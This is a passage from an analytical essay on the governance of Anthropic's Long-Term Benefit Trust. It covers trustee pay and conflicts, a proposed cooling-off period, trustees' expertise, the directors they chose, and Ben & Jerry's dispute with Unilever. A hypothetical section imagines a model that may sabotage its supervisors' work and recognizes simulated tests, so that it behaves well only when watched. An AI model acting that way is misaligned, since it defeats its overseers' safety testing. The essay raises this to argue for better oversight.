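Anthropic's promises about the trustees' finances have become more exact over time. In 2023, Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* reported only that their financial benefit from the company's success would be limited. When Anthropic set out the structure in detail, it called the trustees "financially disinterested". Anthropic (2026) later wrote that new trustees have no financial stake in the company. It was clearest in July 2026, when former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke joined the Trust, writing that trustees hold no equity, do not share in profits, and are "compensated only for their time and service".

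The company's prospectus also describes the trustees as financially disinterested, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, a weaker source because it is an aggregator's version of a news report, adds that the trustees cannot sell the Trust's share. Anthropic therefore promises more on ownership than Nasdaq requires of directors.

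Pay is less clear because Anthropic gave no amounts in that statement. A fixed fee gives trustees no reason to favor profit, but they may still want to keep it. Trustees serve one-year terms, so anyone who relied on the fee would have to think about reappointment every year. Its influence would depend on its size and the trustee's finances. Several hundred thousand dollars might matter a good deal to the head of a charity, while a few thousand would hardly matter to a former Fed chair. Listed American companies generally have to disclose what they pay each director, and Anthropic could do the same for its trustees at almost no cost.

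Anthropic also said Bernanke would contribute to its economic research and other work. This is probably harmless, and the company's economists may learn a lot from him, but he might help with a reassuring study of AI's effect on employment and then, as a trustee, have to judge whether the company was being honest about the harm. Although advising the board on such risks is part of a trustee's job, helping to produce the company's research is closer to consulting, and Anthropic should at least say whether the trustee's fee pays for it.

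### Duties to other institutions

The first two trustees to leave did so because of obligations elsewhere. Jason Matheny, the chief executive of RAND, resigned in December 2023 to avoid possible conflicts with RAND's policy work, according to an Anthropic statement quoted in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. Paul Christiano left in April 2024 to lead AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, a new government body. He had founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on making AI systems act as people intend.

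The worry was that a seat on the Trust would compromise the two men's work at RAND and the institute, although neither job made its holder dependent on Anthropic. RAND advises governments on policies that could bind Anthropic, and a public official responsible for AI safety should not also have duties to a trust whose legal purpose is the same as one developer's. Resigning from the Trust was the simplest way for them to be as independent of Anthropic as their jobs required.

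Recusal from particular decisions would have worked less well. The Trust exists for rare, momentous decisions, and those are the ones in which RAND or the government would be most likely to have an interest. A trustee who has to sit them out is of little use to the Trust.

Only Matheny's conflict was foreseeable, because he already ran RAND when Anthropic's board chose him. The government had not yet created the institute that Christiano joined. The two resignations left three trustees in a body designed for five. A ban on outside work connected with AI would prevent such resignations, but it would also exclude most of the people worth consulting about AI. It would be less restrictive to ask candidates beforehand which of their other duties might force them to resign, and to keep possible successors in mind.

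### From overseer to executive

Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, was president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace when he became a trustee in January 2026. By August he had left the Trust to become Anthropic's first Chief Global Affairs Officer, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. The job puts him in charge of the company's policy work and its relations with governments.

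Screening him in January would probably not have revealed the problem. When he joined the Trust, he had already announced that he would leave Carnegie in July and return to Stanford to lead a research center and a scholarship program. Nothing in that plan suggested that he was interested in a job at Anthropic, and he may not have been.

Anthropic did not say in its announcement when it began discussing the job with Cuéllar. Existing trustees choose new ones, in consultation with the company, and Cuéllar was one of three sitting trustees when the Trust appointed Bernanke in July. If the job talks had begun by then, a future executive helped to choose one of the people who oversee the executives. There is no public evidence that Cuéllar did anything improper, but he moved from the Trust to the company so quickly that even proper conduct is hard to demonstrate.

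The same thing could easily happen again, because the experience that makes someone a credible trustee is also valuable to a company that has to deal with regulators around the world. Neil Buddy Shah, who chairs the Trust, welcomed Cuéllar for his background in law, governance and international affairs. When Daniela Amodei announced his new job, she praised his service in government and the law and said she could think of nobody better prepared to work with governments.

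Fidji Simo made a similar move at OpenAI. She was running the grocery-delivery company Instacart when she joined OpenAI's board in March 2024. In May 2025, OpenAI announced that she would become its chief executive of applications, reporting to Altman, and she started that August. Her conflict was more direct than Cuéllar's, because as a director she could vote on whether Altman, her future boss, kept his job.

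Nasdaq's definition would not have prevented either move. A director who becomes an employee stops being independent when the job begins, but the three-year rule does not cover votes the director cast earlier while hoping for the job.

When Anthropic announced Cuéllar's new job, it said that he had stepped down and that the Trust would choose a successor by its normal process, but it mentioned no cooling-off period. It did not mention a conflict-of-interest policy then, or when it introduced the Trust and announced the appointments of Cuéllar and Bernanke, though the trust agreement might contain one. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), that agreement was still not public in early October 2026, and the Trust did not have to file anything about it. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), which carried a Wall Street Journal article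 shortly before the public filing, also described the Trust's governing provisions as undisclosed. Since Cuéllar was able to resign as a trustee to take a senior job at the company, either the Trust had no cooling-off rule, the rule did not cover such moves, or somebody waived it.

### The founders' circle

Friendships and funding are harder to deal with, because many of the people who worried early about advanced AI knew one another. Some belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good using evidence and argument. Many of its members came to see AI as one of the greatest dangers facing humanity.

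Among the founding trustees, Zach Robinson had the most obvious tie to the movement. He was interim chief executive of Effective Ventures US, which housed several of its projects, and later led the Centre for Effective Altruism. Christiano had a personal tie to Anthropic's founders. When Open Philanthropy made a grant to OpenAI in 2017, it disclosed that Christiano and Dario Amodei, both then at OpenAI, lived in the same house as its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, who was engaged to Daniela Amodei. Christiano would therefore fail a test that excludes anyone who has shared a home with a founder. However, the disclosure was made six years before the Trust was created and doesn't show how close Christiano and Dario Amodei still were in 2023.

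At least three of the five founding trustees also led organizations funded by Open Philanthropy, whose main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, invested in Anthropic in 2021. Open Philanthropy's published grants include money for the Centre for Effective Altruism, the Alignment Research Center and RAND. How much this financial tie mattered depends on how badly each organization needed the money. RAND gets most of its revenue from government contracts and could have managed without the grants, while the effective altruism movement's own organizations relied on Open Philanthropy far more.

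Anthropic can reply that it had little choice. It wanted trustees with "a deep understanding of the risks, benefits, and trajectory of AI", and in 2023 few people outside this circle had spent years thinking about catastrophic risks from AI. Excluding everyone connected with the circle would have favored people who had not considered the danger or did not believe in it. People can also share beliefs without being loyal to each other. Helen Toner, for example, apparently reached OpenAI's board through Karnofsky, yet voted to dismiss its chief executive.

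This is a good answer to anyone who would disqualify trustees for being effective altruists, but a weaker one to worries about friendship and funding. Toner's link to Karnofsky did not make her a friend of Altman. At Anthropic, some of the founders had close ties to the circle themselves, so a trustee from it who moved against them might lose both friends and donors. The tests should therefore be based on whether candidates are close to the founders or need money from people who are, not on their beliefs or movement.

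By late October 2026, four people sat on the Trust: Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who heads the Center for a New American Security, a policy institute; Bernanke; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist. Most of them made their careers well outside effective altruism. They could still fail the funding test, because charities and policy institutes often share some donors, and a job title does not show who funds the work.

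Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". If he is right, the Trust has gained distance from the founders' friends partly by choosing trustees who know less about the dangers that led Anthropic to create it. With five trustees, it could include one or two experts from the founders' circle, publish their ties, and still have a majority with no such ties. A trustee who had lived with a founder could then explain a safety problem to the others without having the deciding vote on that founder's future.

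### Gifts from Anthropic and its founders

The funding test will become harder to pass. In October 2026, Anthropic said it would put 5% of its shares into a new Public Benefit Fund, which is separate from the Trust and will give money to philanthropic organizations, among other uses, as Kahn reported. At the offering price, those shares are worth about $55 billion and the founders' pledge of 80% of their equity adds something like $100 billion, more than almost any donor has ever had to give.

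All four trustees are connected with institutions that raise money. Shah and Fontaine run theirs, Stubbs teaches at Harvard, and Bernanke is a fellow at the Brookings Institution. A gift to Harvard would probably not affect Stubbs, because the university is very rich and he has little to do with its fundraising. A gift would be more likely to influence Shah or Fontaine, because raising money is part of running a nonprofit. There is no sign that either has sought donations from Anthropic's founders. But Shah could someday have to consider replacing directors to remove a chief executive whose donations might pay for health programs at Shah's organization.

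Nasdaq's limits would cover a large enough gift from the company to a charity that a director runs, but not the same gift from a founder's own fortune. A stricter rule for the Trust could forbid gifts from the company, the fund or the founders to any organization that a trustee leads, both during the trustee's term and for a few years afterward. Charities might then lose grants they deserved because of whom they employ, and some would tell their leaders not to join the Trust. The Trust could instead allow such gifts but publish them, which would let outsiders see the conflict without removing it. For organizations that depend on donations, the ban seems worth its drawbacks, and the Trust could reduce them by looking for more trustees who do not run such organizations.

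### The case for a cooling-off period

A cooling-off period would prevent trustees from working for the company until a set time after they left the Trust. The argument for one has four premises:

1. The Trust is useful only if its trustees are willing to act against the company's managers.
2. People are less willing to act against managers who might hire them.
3. Nobody can reliably tell which trustees hope for a job, so careful selection will not solve the problem.
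4. A delay of a year or more makes a future job much less attractive to a sitting trustee.

Anthropic gave the trustees control of board seats so that they could act when advice failed. Someone who values them mainly as advisers might reject the first premise, since good advice often comes from people who get on well with management, but Anthropic could get advice from a panel with no legal powers.

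The second premise is true of only some trustees. Bernanke has already run a central bank, and a job at Anthropic would probably add little to his standing. A policy expert in mid-career could gain much more, including stock, which employees can own and trustees cannot. Only five trustees had left the Trust by October 2026. One of them went to work for the company, and outsiders don't know whether the prospect of the job affected anything he did before he left.

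Cuéllar's case supports the third premise, because his published plans pointed to Stanford. Requiring trustees to report job talks would help once talks had begun, but not with a trustee who merely hoped for an offer and avoided annoying the people who could make one.

The fourth premise is the most open to criticism. A manager could hint that a job will be waiting, or reward a trustee with a consulting contract or a gift to a favorite charity. Still, a job two years away is worth much less than one next month, because the company's needs may change and the manager who gave the hint may have left. American law already applies this reasoning to auditors. An accounting firm cannot audit a listed company if the company's chief executive or chief financial officer worked for the firm on the company's audit during the preceding year.

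The rule would also reduce the number of good candidates. It would hardly matter to retired judges and central bankers, but it might deter people in mid-career in AI safety or technology policy, since Anthropic is one of relatively few employers that want their skills. A long ban would therefore favor eminent people near the end of their careers over those with the most current knowledge of AI. A two-year rule would also have forced Anthropic to do without Cuéllar or wait until 2028 for him.

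One year seems a reasonable compromise. It would match the rule for auditors without shutting anyone out of a career. The rule should bind the company as well as the trustees, because a trustee who has resigned may have little reason to obey the Trust, but Anthropic can commit not to make the offer. If the company urgently needed a particular person, the remaining trustees could allow an exception and publish their reasons.

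The Trust should also require any trustee who starts discussing a job with the company to tell the other trustees immediately and stop taking part in their decisions. This rule would deter almost no one from serving. It would also have let Anthropic say, when it announced Cuéllar's new job, whether the talks had begun before he helped choose Bernanke.

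## What trustees need to know, and whom they have put on the board

A trustee may have no ties to the company and still fail to notice that a director is doing a poor job, or that a safety report leaves out the most worrying evidence. Trustees need to know enough to choose and remove directors, read the company's reports on the dangers of its models, respond to notices of major corporate actions, and advise on policy. Few people could do all of this well, so a trust needs members who are good at different parts of it.

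### What the work requires

Choosing directors mostly requires knowledge of people. Trustees have to know who could do the job, persuade those people to take it, and predict how they would behave in a dispute with the chief executive. Removing a director requires evidence of how that person has behaved, and trustees who relied on management for it would hear only one side. Anthropic's trustees often attend board meetings, a person familiar with the matter told Weinberg, a reporter at The Information, so they can see for themselves whether a director asks the executives hard questions.

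The most technical part of a trustee's job is reading risk reports, in which Anthropic assesses whether a model could cause catastrophic harm and whether the company's safeguards would prevent it. The trustees can ask for an outside review of a report and approve the reviewers. To read a report critically, they need to know what each test measures, how often it would miss the behavior it is meant to detect, and which tests nobody ran. A layperson will find missing tests the hardest to spot, because an experiment that nobody thought of won't appear in the report.

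Trustees need other skills to assess notices of major actions. These notices cover large sales of shares and, according to loops, transfers of a sufficiently capable model. For a sale of shares, trustees need to understand takeovers and what the buyer wants. For a transfer, they need to know what the recipient could do with the model and whether the recipient could protect it from thieves, including foreign governments. Trustees can act on a notice only through the directors, so they also need a good idea of how those directors will vote.

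The trustees' advisory work covers the widest range of subjects. CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* describes it as advising the leadership on major decisions about AI's risks and its effects on society. An economist, a judge or a former general could each contribute. Distinguished people are therefore easiest to find for this part of the job, but it is also the part that management may ignore.

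Outsiders can only estimate how many hours this takes. If the trustees met for two hours every week and spent another two preparing, each would work about 200 hours a year. American company directors usually report somewhat more than that for a single board seat. Weinberg's source said Anthropic pays trustees hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, which suggests it expects regular work. A trustee paid $300,000 for 200 hours of work would earn $1,500 an hour.

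The average time trustees spend on the role matters less than whether they can set aside other work in an emergency. OpenAI's board lost its fight with Sam Altman in five days. Neil Buddy Shah and Richard Fontaine each run an organization, and a dispute over a dangerous model could easily begin in a week when both are traveling. It would help to have at least one trustee without another full-time job.

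### Nine trustees since 2023

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* introduced five founding trustees in 2023. Four more have joined since then.

| Trustee | Served | Background when appointed | Reason for leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | 2023 to present | Chief executive of the Clinton Health Access Initiative | |
| Kanika Bahl | 2023 to January 2026 | Chief executive of Evidence Action, a global health charity | Term ended |
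| Zach Robinson | 2023 to January 2026 | Interim chief executive of Effective Ventures US | Term ended |
| Jason Matheny | 2023 to December 2023 | Chief executive of RAND; former intelligence research official | Possible conflicts with RAND's policy work |
| Paul Christiano | 2023 to April 2024 | AI alignment researcher; founder of the Alignment Research Center | Took a government job in AI safety |
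| Richard Fontaine | June 2025 to present | Chief executive of the Center for a New American Security | |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | January 2026 to August 2026 | President of the Carnegie Endowment; former California Supreme Court justice | Took a job at Anthropic |
| Ben Bernanke | July 2026 to present | Economist; former chair of the Federal Reserve | |
| Christopher Stubbs | October 2026 to present | Harvard physicist and former dean of science | |

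The founding trustees came mainly from AI safety, global health and effective altruism, and Matheny also knew national security well. Later trustees all made their careers in security policy, law, economics or physics. Shah is the only founding trustee still on the board.

The Trust has not had all five members since December 2023. After Christiano left, Anthropic said in a statement, reproduced in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, that the remaining trustees would elect replacements "in due course". Shah, Bahl and Robinson were the only trustees until Fontaine joined 14 months later. When Bernanke joined in July 2026, Anthropic still planned to appoint a fifth trustee, according to Asianet Newsable's *Ben Bernanke Joins Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Cuéllar's departure soon opened a second vacancy. Stubbs filled one of the two, but Anthropic had not announced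 anyone for the other by the time its shares began trading in November.

Among the newer trustees, Cuéllar had done the most work on AI policy. He had helped lead California's working group on frontier AI models and sat on a National Academy of Sciences committee on the ethics of computing research, as CIOL's *Anthropic Appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to AI Oversight Trust* reported.

Stubbs is now the trustee best prepared to examine technical evidence. He was on one of the teams that discovered that the universe's expansion is accelerating, and he was the first project scientist for what became the Rubin Observatory in Chile. He is also a member of JASON, a group of scientists who advise the American government on defense and technology, often on subjects outside their own research. UA.News' *Astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs joins Anthropic trust* reports that he has written about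 how hard it is to reproduce research done with AI, because a model may answer the same question differently each time. This work is relevant to safety testing, though it does not make him a specialist in AI safety.

### The dispute over AI safety expertise

None of the four current trustees specializes in AI alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) or loss of control (when people can no longer correct or stop a system). Christiano was the last alignment researcher on the Trust.

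Critics think this defeats the purpose of the Trust. Some of the major decisions it exists for will depend on technical evidence that the company's staff understand best. Trustees who can't evaluate that evidence will have to take someone else's word for it, probably management's. Mowshowitz makes a version of this complaint when he describes the Trust as a body for good governance and not for AI safety. A discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, relays the related charge that Anthropic has never said clearly how it would decide to stop building more powerful models. Without such a rule, the trustees would have to judge for themselves how much evidence of danger is enough to stop.

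Anthropic's own documents support the critics. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1* (2026), dated two days before trading began, says the Trust should have expertise in "AI safety, national security, public policy, and social enterprise". Fontaine covers national security, Bernanke public policy, and Shah social enterprise, but nobody clearly covers AI safety. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reported that the company also warned investors that advanced AI could pose catastrophic or existential risks and that its safeguards might prove inadequate. It is odd for a company that takes this danger seriously to have an oversight body with no clear specialist in AI safety.

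Defenders can answer that trustees choose directors and do not approve models. Trustees can hear experts on both sides of a technical question, as judges do in cases about medicine and engineering. In a crisis they would need good judgment, and executives and governments would have to take them seriously. Shah described the Trust's standard in similar terms when he praised Bernanke's "expertise, independence, and sound judgment" at the Federal Reserve, according to Asianet Newsable's *Ben Bernanke, ex-US Fed Chair, joins Anthropic's AI benefit trust*. Alignment is also a young field whose specialists disagree about basic questions, so a single expert trustee might give one school of thought too much influence.

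Bernanke's record shows the limits of specialist knowledge. His research on banks and financial crises later won a Nobel prize, yet in March 2007 he told Congress that the damage from risky mortgages seemed likely to be contained. The worst financial crisis since the Depression followed. The defenders can fairly cite this as evidence that experts misjudge dangers in their own field. But his knowledge of the Depression helped him respond to the crisis, and few people would have wanted a Federal Reserve without economists.

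### A risk report whose authors disagree

To see what each kind of trustee could do, suppose six people write a risk report on a new Anthropic model. They gave it 1,000 simulated tasks in which it could have secretly sabotaged its supervisors' work, and it never did. Four of them conclude that Anthropic can release the model. The other two object that the model often seems to recognize simulations, so its good behavior in them may be poor evidence of how it would act in real work. They want two months to build more realistic tests, but management wants to release the model next week because a rival is about to launch its own.

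Much of what the trustees should do requires no knowledge of AI. They should make sure the two dissenters can present their case themselves, not through a manager's summary. They should ask what result would change each side's mind, and whether anyone's bonus or promotion depends on the release date. Bernanke would be good at this, since he spent eight years chairing a committee whose members could vote against him and publish their reasons.

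A trustee with scientific training could go further. By a common rule of thumb, if something never happens in n trials, we can be 95% confident that its true rate is below 3/n. With no sabotage in 1,000 tasks, that limit is 0.3%. But if the model recognized 900 of the tasks as simulations, only 100 are much use as evidence about real work, and the limit rises to 3%. If it recognized all of them, the experiment provides almost no evidence of how the model behaves when it thinks the work is real. Stubbs could do this calculation without help and would see why the objection matters. Astronomers in his field faced a similar problem when they checked whether distant supernovae looked faint because of the universe's expansion or because dust was in the way.

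However, the calculation depends on the figure of 900, and the trustees would need a specialist to assess it. Researchers might get such a figure by reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, but a model could recognize a test without writing that down. The specialist would have to judge how often this happens, whether the tests the dissenters propose would avoid the problem, and whether two months is a realistic estimate or the dissenters expect to need a year. Someone who has built such tests could do this in an afternoon, but the other trustees might not know which of these questions to ask.

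The trustees could consult outside experts, as the defenders suggest. But some experts would probably side with the four authors and others with the two, so the trustees would still have to decide whom to believe. The philosopher Alvin Goldman wrote in 2001 that a novice choosing between experts who disagree can compare their arguments and credentials, find out what other experts think, look for signs of bias, and check how often each has been right before. Several of these methods work badly here, because nobody has a long record of predicting how models this capable behave, and many of the people qualified to judge work for an AI company, used to, or would like to. The trustees' power to approve outside reviewers has the same weakness, because they have to know the field to notice when management proposes reviewers who already agree with it.

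If the trustees concluded that the dissenters were right, they would still have to make the delay happen. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School gave NPR nearly the same example, a dispute over whether to hold a model back for a couple of months of extra tests. He said the founders and employees could then ally against the trustees and neutralize their rights. According to NPR, dissolving the Trust requires the approval of all seven founders and a majority of the voting shareholders. If that is right, the trustees could prevent a dissolution by persuading one founder.

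Technical knowledge therefore has a value that the defenders overlook. Several of the founders are AI researchers, and a researcher is more likely to change position when shown that a test is flawed than when told that a famous economist is worried. A trustee's reputation would matter more to governments and the press, but they have no vote on whether the Trust survives.

In this case, the critics are right that someone who can evaluate the tests has to be involved and should not report to management. But most trustees can have other expertise, as the defenders argue, because three alignment researchers might fully understand the report and still not know how to persuade four directors to vote for a delay. The defenders' argument assumes that if the trustees lack the technical knowledge, the directors they choose will have it.

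### Whom the trustees have elected

By November 2026, the Trust was known to have put four people on Anthropic's board: Jay Kreps in May 2024, Reed Hastings in May 2025, Chris Liddell in February 2026 and Vas Narasimhan in April 2026. For some time it was unclear whether the Trust had elected Liddell because, as loops noticed, Anthropic's announcement of his appointment did not say who had.

Anthropic indirectly confirmed that the Trust had chosen Liddell. When Narasimhan joined the board, Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the Trust now made up a majority. The board then had seven members, and stockholders had elected three of them: Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi, an investor at the venture capital firm Spark Capital. Trust appointees could be a majority only if the Trust had chosen all four of the others, including Liddell. The public filing fits this count,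 because it gives the directors elected through Class T stock a majority of the board's "authorized" members.

"Authorized" seats include vacant ones. Kreps resigned in May 2026, and his seat was still empty in early October, when loops listed the board. In that time the Trust's directors held only three of the six occupied seats. The charter then in force let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. He would therefore have decided the matter if the Trust's three directors had voted to delay a model and the other three to release it. He would presumably have had to stand aside from a vote on his own dismissal, which would have left the Trust's directors ahead by three to two. Anthropic's announcement about a majority was therefore true of the people on the board for only about a month before Kreps resigned.

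The Trust had three trustees when each of the four directors joined the board. They were Shah, Bahl and Robinson when Kreps and Hastings joined, and Shah, Fontaine and Cuéllar when Liddell and Narasimhan joined. None of these trustees was an alignment specialist, although Christiano, who was one, may have had a part in the search for Kreps before leaving the Trust.

Kreps co-founded and ran Confluent, a company that makes software for moving large amounts of data. He had written important software himself, so he could probably follow an engineer's explanation better than most directors. His work was not on AI safety, but the Trust lost its most technical director when he left. Loops presumes he had a conflict of interest.

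Hastings co-founded Netflix and led it for more than 25 years. Anthropic quoted Shah's reasons for choosing him: his leadership experience, his philanthropy, and his commitment to dealing with AI's effects on society. Hastings had recently given $50 million to Bowdoin College, his old college, for work on AI. He also sat on the boards of Microsoft and Facebook. At Facebook he saw what an outside director can and can't do when a founder holds most of the votes, which is useful at Anthropic too. He is now the lead independent director, who usually speaks for the outside directors when they disagree with the chief executive.

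Liddell was chief financial officer of Microsoft and of General Motors, and later a deputy chief of staff in Donald Trump's first White House, so he is well suited to judge a merger, a share sale or a dispute with the government. A skeptic could point out that he is also useful to a company that has to get along with a Trump administration, and that management might have wanted him for that reason. When he joined, Anthropic quoted him as saying that how people govern powerful technologies matters as much as the technologies themselves. Shah said nearly the same thing about institutions when Bernanke became a trustee. Both statements suggest that the Trust deliberately looks for people who know how institutions work.

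Narasimhan is a doctor who runs the drug company Novartis, where he has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 new medicines. Of the four, he has the most experience deciding whether a product is safe enough to release. Drug companies must define success before a trial starts, and independent monitors can recommend stopping a trial that harms patients. He would probably recognize the dissenters' objection in the invented case as a complaint about a badly designed trial.

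However, Narasimhan's experience is on the applicant's side. A drug company argues for its product, and a regulator decides whether the evidence is sufficient and can demand another trial. Anthropic does not need such approval before it releases a model, so as a director Narasimhan would have to ask for extra testing himself, which is close to the opposite of what he does at Novartis.

The Effective Altruism Forum discussion also includes the complaint that at least one of the Trust's directors has shown no interest in existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival. That alone shouldn't disqualify a director, since people can learn about a danger after they join a board. The complaint is more serious when applied to the whole group, because the Trust has filled its seats with capable executives who would each be a good choice for an ordinary large company, and has chosen no one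 whose main work is on the dangers that set Anthropic apart from such a company.

### The safety and risk committee

Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October 2026 were Narasimhan and Liddell, according to The Standard. The Trust chose both men, so the trustees can replace either if the committee does its work badly. Neither is a founder or an employee, which makes the committee more independent of management than the nominations committee, where Daniela Amodei has a seat.

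The committee is weak in technical expertise. Narasimhan understands trials and Liddell understands financial controls and government, but neither has worked as an AI researcher. OpenAI's equivalent committee has a better-qualified chair, the machine-learning professor Zico Kolter. Narasimhan and Liddell also cannot settle a disagreement by vote, because they are the only two members. If Narasimhan found the dissenters convincing and Liddell did not, the question would have to go to the full board without a recommendation.

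Dario Amodei would be the person on that board best able to evaluate the tests. He is an AI researcher who co-wrote an early AI safety paper with Christiano and has thought about these problems for at least ten years. The other directors would benefit from his knowledge, but they would be reviewing a release he wanted. Without a specialist of their own, they would have to rely on him to explain why the dissenters were wrong.

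The trustees could reasonably leave technical questions to the board if they had chosen a director who could answer them. The seat Kreps left was the obvious place for one. A specialist on the board would read risk reports as a normal part of the job, vote on how to respond, and be able to join the safety and risk committee as its third member. A specialist among the trustees would learn of problems later and could act on them only by replacing directors, but could tell the other trustees whether the board had handled a warning properly. If the trustees could find only one specialist, they would do better to put that person on the board.

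## Commitment to the mission, and the risk of doing too little or too much

Expertise helps a trustee recognize a danger, but responding to it usually hurts the company in some way. Commitment to the mission means being willing to hold back a product, lose a customer or dismiss a popular chief executive when the mission requires it.

Anthropic's founders talk about the dangers of AI a great deal, so a trustee who merely agrees with them can sound committed to the mission without ever having made the company give anything up. The difference between agreement and commitment shows when the founders change their minds. In February 2026, Anthropic relaxed its safety policy. Fried and Reiter cite a Wall Street Journal report that the company used to pause work on a model it might class as dangerous, but would no longer do so if a competitor had released a comparable or better one. There is a serious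 case for this change, since a pause by one careful company may only help less careful ones. A committed trustee might have accepted it after asking what evidence would still make the company stop, a question that a trustee who simply trusted the founders would have had little reason to ask.

Activists may be very willing to make the company accept sacrifices, but for causes outside its mission. A trustee who used Anthropic's board seats to make the company campaign on abortion would be an activist in this sense, whatever the merits of the cause. Most cases are less clear, because a mission to benefit humanity can be stretched to cover almost anything.

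### Agents without principals

Fried and Reiter argue that mission guardians can fail by doing too much as well as too little. Directors elected by stockholders have principals, people who can judge their results and replace them. Guardians act for society, which can do neither, so Fried and Reiter call them "agents without principals", answerable only to themselves.

Their next premise is that nobody can measure how much a company's AI benefits humanity. A board can pay a manager for raising profit, which it can measure, but no contract can reward guardians for increasing that benefit. Giving guardians shares would reward them for profit, which they may have to sacrifice.

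Fried and Reiter conclude that guardians have no boss or bonus to keep them committed to the mission. Guardians may give way to investors, founders and staff who want growth. They may also hurt investors in pursuit of the mission and end up with the opposite of what they wanted. Fried and Reiter call this outcome "double trouble" and the chance of it "Ben & Jerry's risk", after the company where they think it first happened. They count OpenAI's failed dismissal of Sam Altman as the second case.

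The premise about principals is only partly true of Anthropic's trustees, who serve one-year terms and can lose their powers to a stockholder override. The premise about incentives is sounder, but it doesn't show that guardians will probably fail. Judges aren't paid more for deciding cases well, yet most of them try to because they care about the work and their reputation among lawyers. They also have statutes to follow and higher courts to correct them, while a trustee has little guidance beyond a sentence about humanity. The lack of incentives therefore makes it more important to choose the right people. Gadinis (2026) makes the related point, in slides for a law class, that these structures give mission-minded people more freedom to choose but don't determine what they choose.

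### The prediction of drift

Most earlier critics expected guardians to do too little. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, published in the Harvard Law Review in 2025, describes how OpenAI and Anthropic gave their boards unusually wide discretion to counter the pressure for profit. It concludes that a drift back toward profit may be inevitable. Fried and Reiter say the article treats employees with equity as "superstakeholders" who will care more about profit than the mission.

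Fried and Reiter cite other scholars who identify further pressures. Investors who pay in installments can threaten to withhold the next payment. A large technology partner can use its influence in the same way, and a founder whom the company can't do without can block a policy by opposing it.

The revolt of OpenAI's staff in 2023 fits this account well. The account fits Anthropic less clearly, because many people joined the company for its mission and might support a trustee who defended it. But trustees can also drift from the mission without facing a revolt, if they accept one exception after another because each has a good commercial argument behind it and none seems worth resisting. The change to Anthropic's safety policy could be such an exception or a sensible correction, and outsiders don't know whether any trustee argued against it.

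### Ben & Jerry's under Unilever

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded the ice-cream company Ben & Jerry's in 1978 and used it to promote causes such as sustainable farming. By 1999 its share price had fallen by nearly half from its peak, which attracted buyers. *Preserving Social Mission in Corporate Demergers* (van den Hoek, 2025) reports that the company's board insisted that any buyer accept an independent board to look after the social mission. Unilever, a consumer-goods company, agreed and bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000 for $43.60 a share.

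The new board had eleven seats. Unilever filled two, one with the chief executive it appointed. Independent directors held the other nine. They chose their own colleagues and successors, and one of them could lose a seat only if a majority of them asked for it. The board had primary responsibility for the social mission and could block uses of the trademark that it reasonably thought would damage the integrity of the brand. Unilever controlled finance and operations and, through the chief executive, all the staff. The agreement did not specify how to settle questions that fell under both the board's authority and Unilever's.

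For two decades, the two sides kept their quarrels private, although the independent directors sometimes considered suing. In 2008, the chief executive proposed closing a plant in Waterbury, Vermont. The directors objected that this would devastate the local economy and conflict with the mission, and Unilever kept the plant open. This account comes from the board's own later court complaint. If it is accurate, the directors made Unilever bear a real cost for the mission.

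The quarrel that became public was about Israel. An Israeli businessman, Avi Zinger, had made and sold the ice cream under license since the late 1980s, in Israel and in territories Israel has controlled since 1967. Campaigners began pressing the board around 2014 to stop sales in the territories. The board started a fact-finding mission in 2019, and in July 2020 it told management to plan an end to sales in Israeli settlements. But Israeli law bars companies from discriminating between customers by location, so Zinger could not lawfully stop selling in the settlements while still selling in Israel.

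On 19 July 2021, over Unilever's objections, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew Zinger's license when it expired at the end of 2022. The chief executive also promised that the brand would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The directors had not agreed to this, and told NBC so. Zinger sued, and at least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever's securities.

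Unilever settled with Zinger in June 2022 by giving him permanent rights to the business in Israel and the territories. Until then, he had needed Ben & Jerry's consent whenever his license came up for renewal. The board voted five to two to sue Unilever, failed to get an injunction, and settled that December. Unilever promised $5 million for human rights and humanitarian groups and regular purchases from Palestinian almond growers, but the two sides soon went to arbitration over which groups should get the money. In November 2024 the board sued again, accusing Unilever of breaking the settlement and blocking its public statements. Unilever denied the claims.

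In December 2025, Unilever finished moving its ice-cream brands into a separate company, The Magnum Ice Cream Company. Magnum limited independent directors to nine years, including years already served, which removed Anuradha Mittal, who had chaired the board since 2018, and two of her colleagues. The remaining independent directors resigned because they would not sign Magnum's code of conduct, leaving only the owner's two appointees. Magnum planned to name a new independent chair, who would then choose the other independent directors.

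The former directors challenged these changes in court. Magnum told Marrow that the changes complied with the merger agreement and were ordinary corporate governance (*Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company*). In August 2026 a judge dismissed large parts of the suit against Unilever, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026).

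### How much the chair explains

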